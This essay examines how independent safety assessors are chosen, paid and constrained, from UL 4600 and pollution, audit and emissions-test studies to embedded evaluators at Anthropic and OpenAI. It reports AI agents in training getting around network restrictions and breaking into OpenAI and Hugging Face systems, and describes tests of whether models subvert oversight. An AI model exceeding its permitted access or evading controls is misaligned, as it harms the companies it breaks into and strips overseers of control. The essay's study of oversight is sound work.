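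The two companies also knew each other well. Edge Case was leading the work on UL 4600, and Uber's head of safety, Nat Beuse, was among the first members of the panel that approved the standard. These ties do not show that the review was lenient. In 2019 very few people had experience of safety cases for driverless cars, so Uber would have had trouble finding a competent reviewer with no ties to the company, which is easier in an older industry.

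Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, bought Uber's division in 2021 and adopted the framework. It has since published the first four levels of its own safety argument, whose top claims include that the vehicle is fail-safe and that the company is trustworthy. Waymo has also published its approach, including a method for judging how credible its evidence and arguments are. Outsiders can see from these documents what the companies think they need to prove, but they would have to examine the underlying evidence to judge whether the companies have proved it, and companies prefer to keep that evidence confidential.

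de Gelder and Op den Camp (2020), in *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios*, noted that in the United States the developer and the assessor were often the same organisation. The two engineers, from the Dutch research institute TNO, proposed a way for an outsider to check a car without seeing confidential details. The developer and the assessor first agree on a list of tests that covers the conditions in which the car will drive. The developer runs them, mostly in simulation, and gives the assessor only a rating for each one: fail, acceptable, fair or good. The assessor then repeats some of the tests with a real car, choosing those where a rating is missing or looks odd, plus some spot checks. If the car does worse than the developer reported, the result counts against it. The assessor advises a public authority, which makes the decision.

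Spot checks can work well against a developer that inflates many of its ratings. If 10% of 1,000 reported ratings are inflated and the assessor repeats 20 tests at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them has an inflated rating. If only 1% are inflated, the chance drops to 18%. These figures assume that a single run with a real car will expose an inflated rating. It often won't, because a car that fails one time in 50 will usually pass.

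Under the proposal, the assessor has less to read than under UL 4600 but gets evidence that the developer did not produce. The two approaches would work well together. In the pedestrian example, the developer would have explained in a safety case why it thought a 3% limit was good enough, and a few night-time runs with a dummy in dark clothes might have shown that it wasn't.

### Objections and replies

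Critics of UL 4600 object that it lets developers decide what "safe" means. Under the standard, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case defines what is acceptable. Koopman and Widen note that this gives developers considerable latitude. A company could define safety as causing fewer injuries than human drivers do on average, and might then pay little attention to robotaxis that block fire engines. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. Eleven were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergencies, so a citywide average could also hide who was bearing the risk.

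One reply is that no single limit would suit a robotaxi, a mining truck and a small delivery robot, all of which UL 4600 is meant to cover. ISO 26262 sets no number either, and defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts". UL 4600 also counts damage to property and the environment as losses, along with injuries to people. And because the developer has to write down its definition, the assessor can challenge it. An assessor could reasonably find a definition inadequate if it leaves out fire engines.

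This answer works for the assessor, but the people who share the road with the cars may never see the definition of acceptable risk. A regulator could fix that by setting the acceptable level of risk for each type of vehicle and leaving developers to argue that they meet it. Koopman has also been looking for a way to turn UL 4600 into regulation, and in a May 2025 post in *Autonomous System Safety* discussed how to make it "objective and repeatable for regulatory use", which is close to what American law requires of a federal car standard.

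A second complaint is that the developer chooses and pays its assessor. Experiments with auditors in other industries suggest this is a serious problem. Accreditation helps keep out assessors who are incompetent or obviously compromised, but an accredited firm still wants to be hired again. Koopman's suggestion of requiring a favourable assessment before launch would make the problem worse in one respect, because managers who can't launch without one have more reason to look for a lenient assessor.

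The market for advice also makes independent assessment harder. Edge Case has helped write the standard, offers templates and tools for building safety cases, and reviews developers' work. It can do all of this honestly, but a company that used it to build a safety case would need a different assessor. UL's standards body avoids this conflict by not selling assessments. A separate company, also called UL, does sell them, but developers can use other assessors.

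The most serious criticism of UL 4600 is that companies do not have to follow it or disclose whether they do. Koopman's *Debunking AV Industry Positions on Standards and Regulations* accuses them of trying to avoid both regulation and their own industry's safety standards. An article in SAE Update (2023) suggests that they could publicly pledge to follow UL 4600 and a few other standards.

UL 4600 doesn't require any specific sensor, software or design, so the objection companies often raise, that binding rules would stifle innovation, is a weak argument against it. Confidentiality is a better argument, because engineers may be franker about a weakness if they know that competitors and injured people's lawyers won't read their safety case. A frank safety case that only a few people see may prevent more accidents than a bland published one.

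However, a company could keep that benefit and still name its assessor, say which edition of the standard the assessor used, publish its definition of acceptable risk and disclose whether the assessor had any unresolved objections. These disclosures would not tell competitors how the software works.

Congress is considering bills that would require safety cases, including one for self-driving trucks that UL Standards & Engagement describes. Even without a new law, insurers could demand an assessment. An insurer that covers a robotaxi fleet will pay for many of the fleet's mistakes, so it could insist on an external assessor, read the full report and charge more if the assessor had doubts. The developer would probably still pay the assessor, but the insurer could reject one it did not trust.

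## What makes an assessor independent, and what experiments show

An assessor's independence from a developer depends on who selects the assessor, who pays them, who can dismiss them, who controls what they see, who decides what outsiders may read, and where their next job will come from. Each is worth checking separately. For example, an insurer that can reject an assessor but leaves the developer to pay removes only one of the developer's sources of influence. ISO 26262's levels of independence mostly concern the reporting line, so a company can satisfy them and keep most of these sources of influence. The best evidence on the effect of removing several at once comes from factories in western India.

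### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays a private firm, whose staff visit three times, sample the plant's air and water discharges, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertifies each audit team every two years, a firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, which means many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

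In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change how a random half of 473 plants were audited. They assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges, which do not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

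Near the end of the trial, the colleges also retested a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had put 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. An auditor inventing a reading has reason to choose one just under the limit, because it keeps the plant out of trouble and looks less suspicious than a very low one.

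Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut that to about 5%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more breaches at the plants assigned to them by lottery, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants with lottery-assigned auditors also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This result is less solid than the one on reporting, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate. Almost all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues have a good explanation based on how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure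 or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where somebody was likely to act on them, which is a reason to doubt that an honest UL 4600 report will achieve much if only the developer reads it.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began, at the start of the second year. The higher fee is unlikely to have worked alone. Auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per plant than under the old system, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more, so an auditor interested only in money would have taken the extra fee and kept inventing readings. Duflo and colleagues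 also cite research on hospitals in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corrupt purchasing only when the chance of an audit was fairly high.

### Selection and payment

The trial left some of the six holds in place, as a comparison with two of the arrangements from aircraft and cars makes clear.

| | FAA unit member | External assessor under UL 4600 | Auditor in the Gujarat trial |
|---|---|---|---|
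| Who selects them? | The company proposes; the FAA approves | The developer | A lottery |
| Who pays? | The company | The developer | A central pool, at a fixed rate |
| Who can dismiss them? | The company or the FAA | The developer, within the contract | Not the plant |
| Who controls what they see? | The company, though the FAA can demand its files | The developer | The plant, which knew the visit dates |
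| Who decides what outsiders read? | Mostly the company, unless the FAA asks | The developer | The auditor, who reported to the regulator as well as the plant |
| Where does the next job come from? | The company | The developer or its competitors | Another lottery, or plants outside the trial |

There is some evidence that who chooses an assessor matters more than who pays, although people who distrust company-paid assessors usually object to the payment. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, by Pensamiento and Valdés, describes a laboratory experiment in which people played auditors for real money, reporting on a supplier after seeing imperfect evidence of how responsibly it behaved. In one version the supplier paid the auditor, who had to wait at a screen until the supplier clicked a button to send the money. In another the supplier also chose the auditor. Auditors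 were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially if the evidence looked bad, but not when it had only paid them.

The lenient auditors were no more likely than the others to believe that the supplier behaved well, so they seem to have been returning a favour. This matters for the choice of remedy, because the threat of a second visit can deter an auditor who knows that a report is too kind, but not one who sincerely believes it. The Gujarat result is consistent with this, since the same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them. But a short experiment can't reproduce years of working together, which give an assessor's honest opinion much more time to drift.

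*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Audits of the same factory found 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand buying its goods did, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. This seems to contradict the experiment, but a factory that pays may also choose the auditor. The campaign group Human Rights Watch describes arrangements in which suppliers rather than brands both appointed and paid the auditors. The 8% may therefore include the effect of choosing, which the study did not measure separately.

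If the main problem is that developers choose their own assessors, a fairly cheap remedy would be for an accreditation body to pick the assessor from a list while the developer went on paying a fixed fee.

Italy has tried something like this nationwide. Town councils there must have professional auditors check their budgets, and until 2011 mayors chose the auditors. Vannutelli's *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (2022) studied a law that replaced the mayor's choice with a lottery. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so she could compare towns that had switched with towns that hadn't yet. The share of auditors serving a second term in the same town fell from 57% to 1%, and the share living in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%. Budget surpluses rose by 8% and spending on debt repayment by 9%, mainly because towns collected more property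 tax.

Barone, Conti and Narciso found that, after the same reform, towns' reported finances got worse, chiefly in places with little social capital (weak civic trust and cooperation). They also tested the accounts against Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of real accounts that made-up numbers often break, and found fewer signs of invented figures in those places. These results suggest that the new auditors made the books more truthful.

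Both papers favour the lottery, but their findings about surpluses conflict, perhaps because they used different methods or chose different towns. Until someone resolves the conflict, the Italian evidence is much weaker than Gujarat's, because a larger surplus can be read as good management and a smaller one as honest accounting. In Gujarat the colleges measured the pollution themselves, so they could identify auditors' errors. Large Italian cities disliked the reform, and in 2019 they won back the right to appoint the heads of their audit committees.

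### Dismissal and the next job

A company rarely needs to dismiss an assessor, because it can decline to renew the contract. Italian auditors could serve two terms before the reform, so only first-term auditors could win reappointment by pleasing the mayor. Vannutelli found that the lottery improved finances more in towns where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term. She treats this result as only suggestive, but it supports giving assessors one fixed, non-renewable term.

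The clearest evidence of how the prospect of future business affects assessors comes from American garages. New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price at roughly $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. The garages also sell repairs, which can be worth over $2,000 a year per car. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests and found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year. For each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, a garage passed about one more in every hundred cars that should have failed.

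Two checks make it unlikely that neighbourhoods with many garages simply have cleaner cars. Competitors had no such effect on garages with no customers to lose, which test only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and universities. Competitors also had little effect on tests of cars from 2001 onwards, whose onboard computers are harder to trick. The state was policing the garages, and in 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 inspections, some of them undercover, and revoked 66 licences.

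In *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, Habte and Holm (2022) found the same pattern in 22.5 million Swedish roadworthiness tests, although Sweden had designed its market to discourage cheating. A larger supply of UL 4600 assessors might therefore make assessments both cheaper and more lenient, unless someone other than the developer assigns the work.

An assessor may also hope for a job at the company they assess. The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for people moving in either direction between AI companies and their auditors.

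### What the assessor sees and what others read

A company can leave an assessor free to report anything and still control what the assessor sees. Plants in the Gujarat trial knew when the auditor would come and could switch on their filters for the day. Surprise visits alone may not achieve much. Short and colleagues found only about 0.2 more violations per factory when an audit was unannounced, a difference that could be due to chance. A surprise visit would be even less useful for a machine-learned component, because the evidence a developer might prefer to hide, such as the results of networks it trained and discarded, is on a computer. An assessor would do better with a contractual right to see complete test records and to talk with engineers in private.

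Control over the report is harder to detect, because a report with findings removed can still contain only true statements. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that they had been asked to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails. If the assessor has to send the first draft to a regulator or insurer as well as to the company, the regulator or insurer can compare it with the final version. This only works if the first draft is honest. In Gujarat the old auditors' reports also went to the regulator, and many were fabricated.

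### Enron and its auditor

The energy company Enron had nearly all six holds over its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. In November Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits for four years, largely through partnerships it had kept off its books, and went bankrupt the next month.

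Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which was more than $9 billion a year. Andersen's accounts suggested that it could afford to lose any client, but the position of David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, depended on keeping Enron. Anyone judging an assessor's financial independence should therefore consider the people who do the work as well as the firm's accounts.

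Enron could also influence who advised Duncan. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen's head office, had objected to how Enron accounted for some of its partnerships. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters, though he kept his job. Many of Boeing's unit members reported undue pressure in 2016, but Bass's case shows that a company can also influence a review without bribes or threats, by having a critical reviewer moved.

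One bankruptcy can't show how much the consulting fees were to blame, because Andersen would have wanted to keep a $25 million audit in any case. Congress nonetheless limited several of the ways a company can influence its auditor in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Auditors may no longer sell many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and independent directors rather than managers hire the auditor. A new oversight board decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Its inspections are roughly equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks.

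The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the American securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2014 the EU required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms, generally after ten years.

### The diesel cars that recognised a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official emissions tests but polluted heavily on the road. According to AEI, an American think tank, their nitrogen oxide emissions were up to 40 times the legal standard in smaller engines and up to nine times in larger ones. Volkswagen first blamed a software fault, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates American car emissions, found that the software detected when a car was being tested and turned on the emissions controls.

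In Europe, national authorities had approved these cars based on tests by technical services that manufacturers pay. This obvious conflict of interest doesn't fully explain the failure. The test was a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory, and an honest technician who followed it would have recorded a pass. The EPA, which didn't depend on Volkswagen for income, also certified the cars for about six years.

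Researchers at West Virginia University, on a contract from a non-profit group, exposed the problem by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Both they and the EPA were financially independent of Volkswagen, but the researchers measured something Volkswagen had not prepared for. The maker's payments may have mattered in another way, by giving the test services little reason to wonder whether a car behaved differently outside the laboratory. A service that raised the question would have annoyed its customer, and no rule required it to ask.

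The European Commission proposed in 2016 that car makers stop paying test services directly, as AutoInformed's *Swedish Government Leaves Vehicle Inspection Intervals Intact* reports. The law that the EU adopted in 2018, and applied from September 2020, relied mainly on other measures, and manufacturers still generally pay the test services. Regulators now audit these services regularly, and national authorities must test a minimum number of cars already on sale. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls and impose fines of up to €30,000 per car. Separately, the EU began requiring on-road emissions tests for new models in 2017.

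These changes resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, but without the random assignment of auditors. They should catch a car that cheats on a known test, and they give a test service some reason to fear that its work will look careless. But a manufacturer can still choose the test service and the country where it seeks approval, and that approval is valid throughout the EU. National authorities may therefore be in the same position as the New York garages, whose customers can go to a competitor.

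### Capture without bribery

None of these cases required a corrupt assessor. Bennett and colleagues report that undercover investigations of emissions testing rarely find bribes, and that the mechanics mostly earn hourly wages. They also cite research showing that mechanics who change jobs adopt the new garage's pass rate. These mechanics presumably know as much as before and have learned how people do things there.

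The same can happen to an outsider who works with one company for a long time. Suppose an assessor reviews a robotaxi developer's reports of cars driving into closed lanes. The engineers sort these into perception errors, mapping errors and "unusual layouts", and they don't count unusual layouts as failures. A new assessor might ask why, but after a year of using the same categories may stop noticing the third one. The assessor also needs the engineers to find files and explain results, and will get faster answers by being pleasant to work with.

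Andersen was an extreme case. Its staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron had hired Andersen people, including its chief accounting officer, to run its accounts. The auditors were checking the work of former colleagues with the same training.

Short and colleagues found that audit teams reported 4% fewer violations when they included somebody who had inspected the factory before. They adjusted for the number of earlier audits, so this isn't simply because factories fix problems over time. They suggest that returning auditors look again at whatever they looked at last time and come to see matters as the factory's managers do. Changing the auditors from time to time would help, but several managers of auditing companies said they liked sending the same ones back because it made the audit quicker.

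### What separation costs

A flaw reaches the people who decide only if an assessor notices it and then reports it. As an invented example, suppose an insider notices 60% of serious flaws and reports half of those, while an outsider notices 25% and reports 95% of those. The insider then reports 30% of all serious flaws and the outsider about 24%. If the outsider could see all the test records and noticed 40%, the outsider's figure would rise to 38%. Independence improves reporting, but it helps overall only if that gain outweighs any loss in noticing.

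Problems were easy to detect in Gujarat, where anyone with the right equipment could measure a chimney's emissions. They were also easy to detect at a Pakistani clothing factory that auditors certified in 2012, weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers there. Short and colleagues mention locked emergency exits and barred windows, which auditors can recognise without special training. Outsiders can spot problems like these almost as well as insiders can. A safety case for a neural network is much harder to judge, so the Gujarat result probably exaggerates how much independence alone would improve its assessment.

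Skill and independence had effects of similar size in the factory audits. Teams recorded 0.14 more violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken, so four courses would make about as much difference as having the brand pay for the audit instead of the factory. More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each additional year of experience added less. These are correlations, and Short and colleagues had no independent check on whether the auditors were right. But they suggest that a perfectly independent novice is not necessarily a safer choice than a well-trained assessor.

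The Italian evidence is mixed on how much auditors' expertise matters. In one version of her abstract, Vannutelli reports that the lottery helped more when the auditors had greater expertise, and suggests a trade-off between bias and information. In the version she revised in 2023, she finds that much of the improvement in small towns came from auditors who were new to checking towns. They had as much general accounting experience as the old auditors but lacked familiarity with town budgets, which seems to have done little harm.

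Accuracy bonuses are another part of the Gujarat reform that may be hard to copy. The researchers could pay auditors for accuracy because the colleges supplied a second reading that was close to the truth. Nobody has a comparable check on the claim that a driving system is acceptably safe. If a regulator paid assessors for agreeing with a second assessor, both would have a reason to give the opinion they expected from the other, usually the conventional one. Bonuses would work better for the parts of a safety case that someone can measure again, such as how often the system misses pedestrians in a new set of images.

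Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. The Italian lottery appointed auditors for three years, and Vannutelli found that the gains appeared as soon as the new auditor arrived and stayed about the same throughout the term. The auditors apparently learned the job quickly and showed no sign of becoming more lenient. But town budgets follow a common format, whereas an assessor who has learned one developer's software may have to start almost from the beginning with the next.

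## Third-party assessment of AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release, much as American car makers certify their own cars. Outsiders have tested some of these models for several years, but with little authority. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has said that people should not regard its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude as an audit. It worked under confidentiality agreements, without enough access for a proper evaluation, and with no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release.

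Break-ins at two AI companies in 2026 gave outside assessors a larger role. Between May and July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?* that engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, promised outside assessors permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same.

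### METR inside Anthropic

The first such arrangement began in October, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the company's reasons for it. Six METR staff have office space at Anthropic and use its equipment. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of the models. Excluding the architecture may matter because it partly determines how easily anyone can monitor a model's reasoning. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the missing text.

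These terms came out of hard bargaining. Amodei had said that assessors should publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, although the key worked only for public models and METR believes it lost no sensitive information.

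METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It relies on donors and public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access, which gives it some of the same reasons to be tactful as an assessor who could lose a fee. Anthropic likens the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for a regulator, so a bank can't ask them to leave.

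Anthropic writes periodic risk reports, which are the nearest thing in AI to a safety case. METR reviews sections of them using non-public evidence and publishes its reviews in more than one version. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of a section about AI that automates AI research, together with an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. An appendix explains how the two versions differ. Publishing both versions is a useful check because readers can see what METR thought before and after the company's changes, which they can't do when an assessor publishes only a final report.

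Anthropic's other assessors have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it requires this approval from new assessors while they learn how its models operate. This may be a sensible way to protect secrets, but a favourable report published on these terms is weaker evidence than one from METR, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

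Anthropic has also hired Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but so was Enron's auditor, so size does not guarantee independence. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a commercial reason to want the public to trust the technology.

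### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names four outside groups.

Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. It will send six people for four months to test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. Goodfire, which develops tools for seeing what happens inside a model, will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training.

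Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to assessment, because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The other three pilots are assessments, but each covers a narrow subject. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded assessor.

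Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and workspace. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of confidential material.

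Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in training and testing. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over management should at least read them. Transluce will also publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals, so readers will know if, for example, OpenAI refuses to provide incident logs.

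Critics say the programme breaks Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which employees some of the assessors speak to, and that each assessor has different terms. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce itself supports the article's central point, stating that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI responded in a statement to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, which lends this response some support.

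### Governments and the White House accord

Government institutes also test models. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among its outside testers. These institutes don't need fees from developers, but they test by agreement with the developer and have no power of their own to block a release.

The European Union has stronger powers, because its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its sale and fine the provider. A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet the Act's requirements. The code asks for independent outside evaluators, but excuses a company that has already shown a similar model to be safe, or that looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both the code and a Californian law on AI safety. It describes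 the company's own processes, so it resembles a manufacturer's procedures manual more than an outside assessor's finding.

The main US commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the largest developers signed in September 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work without them. The accord is voluntary, and some signers may satisfy it with existing arrangements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that the November pilots support its commitments under the accord.

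| | METR at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | UK and US government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person | The government, which uses its own staff |
| Who pays? | Donors and public bodies | Anthropic | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Taxpayers |
| Who grants access? | Anthropic, with three categories off limits | Anthropic; terms unsettled in September | OpenAI, request by request | The company, by agreement |
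| Who may redact or delay the report? | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | Anthropic, which gives Faculty fewer publication rights than METR | OpenAI may request redactions; results on internal-only models stay private | Depends on the agreement |
| Who can stop a release? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | The company; other parts of government have separate powers |

### Who may talk to an assessor

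On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was the job.

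All three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, according to thezvi. The public accounts don't settle who is right, and both could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an assessor something the assessor needs to know, for example that engineers saw strange network traffic two months before anyone investigated.

The dismissals could therefore weaken assessment even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because an employee who can't tell which conversations are permitted will probably avoid the assessor. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

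Under American law since 2020, neither the FAA nor an aircraft manufacturer may stop members of the manufacturer's certification unit from talking to FAA staff. Sources who talk to a private assessor of an AI company have no such protection. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects certain safety employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in their own company. It does not list private assessors, so an engineer who took the same concern to METR could not rely on that part of the law.

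In its pilots, OpenAI approves contact between assessors and employees in advance. Apollo Research may talk to employees on a list. NPR reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. No assessor can read employees' Slack messages. Under these rules, someone like the Boeing engineer who asked colleagues in 2015 about the failure of a single sensor could not raise the question privately with the assessor unless OpenAI had put that person on the list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on it.

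Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is easier to defend, because employees can be wrong, as one Boeing engineer was about how MCAS would respond to a faulty sensor. Apollo can still use what employees say to decide where to look, and it may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But Apollo's access is limited, so it may not be able to see the records that would confirm an employee's claim.

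### Four levels of assurance

In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an assessment justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including models that the company uses only internally.

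If a company claims that agents in its test environment can't reach the internet, a first-level auditor would mostly test the environment the company provided. A second-level auditor would have more internal information, such as incident records, and would rely less on the company's statements. A fourth-level auditor would have to rule out significant deception, for example by establishing that the company had no undisclosed test environment. A fourth-level audit of Boeing would have uncovered the 2012 simulator test whether or not Boeing disclosed it.

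Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which was best practice when they wrote, as a baseline for advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say nobody can yet carry out assessments at the two highest levels. METR's work at Anthropic probably comes close to the second level, because it covers the company's practices and incidents as well as its models. OpenAI's pilots look closer to the first. Both companies call their assessors "embedded", so labelling the assessments by level would help readers who might otherwise give them the same weight.

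To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would require disclosure of financial ties and standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the company's. They would share full reports with the company's board and sometimes with regulators, and the public might get a shorter version. A separate body, modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms, would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from the scheme, though the standard terms would limit what they could agree to privately.

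The paper calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Donors already support METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Accenture and Anthropic together expect to invest at least $2 billion over five years, or $400 million a year. If both plans hold, most of the growth in assessment capacity will be in work that developers buy. Government funding would end assessors' financial dependence on developers but expose them to politics and budget cuts. Insurers could pay, since they want to know the real risk, but only if a developer buys enough cover for that risk to matter to the insurer.

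A pooled fund looks most promising because it copies the part of the Gujarat pollution trial that stopped auditors' income from depending on the plants they audited. If the six companies in the White House accord each paid $20 million a year, the fund would receive $120 million a year. Companies could still influence assessors by choosing which ones to admit, so the fund would need to assign assessors as well as pay them.

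### Who can refuse

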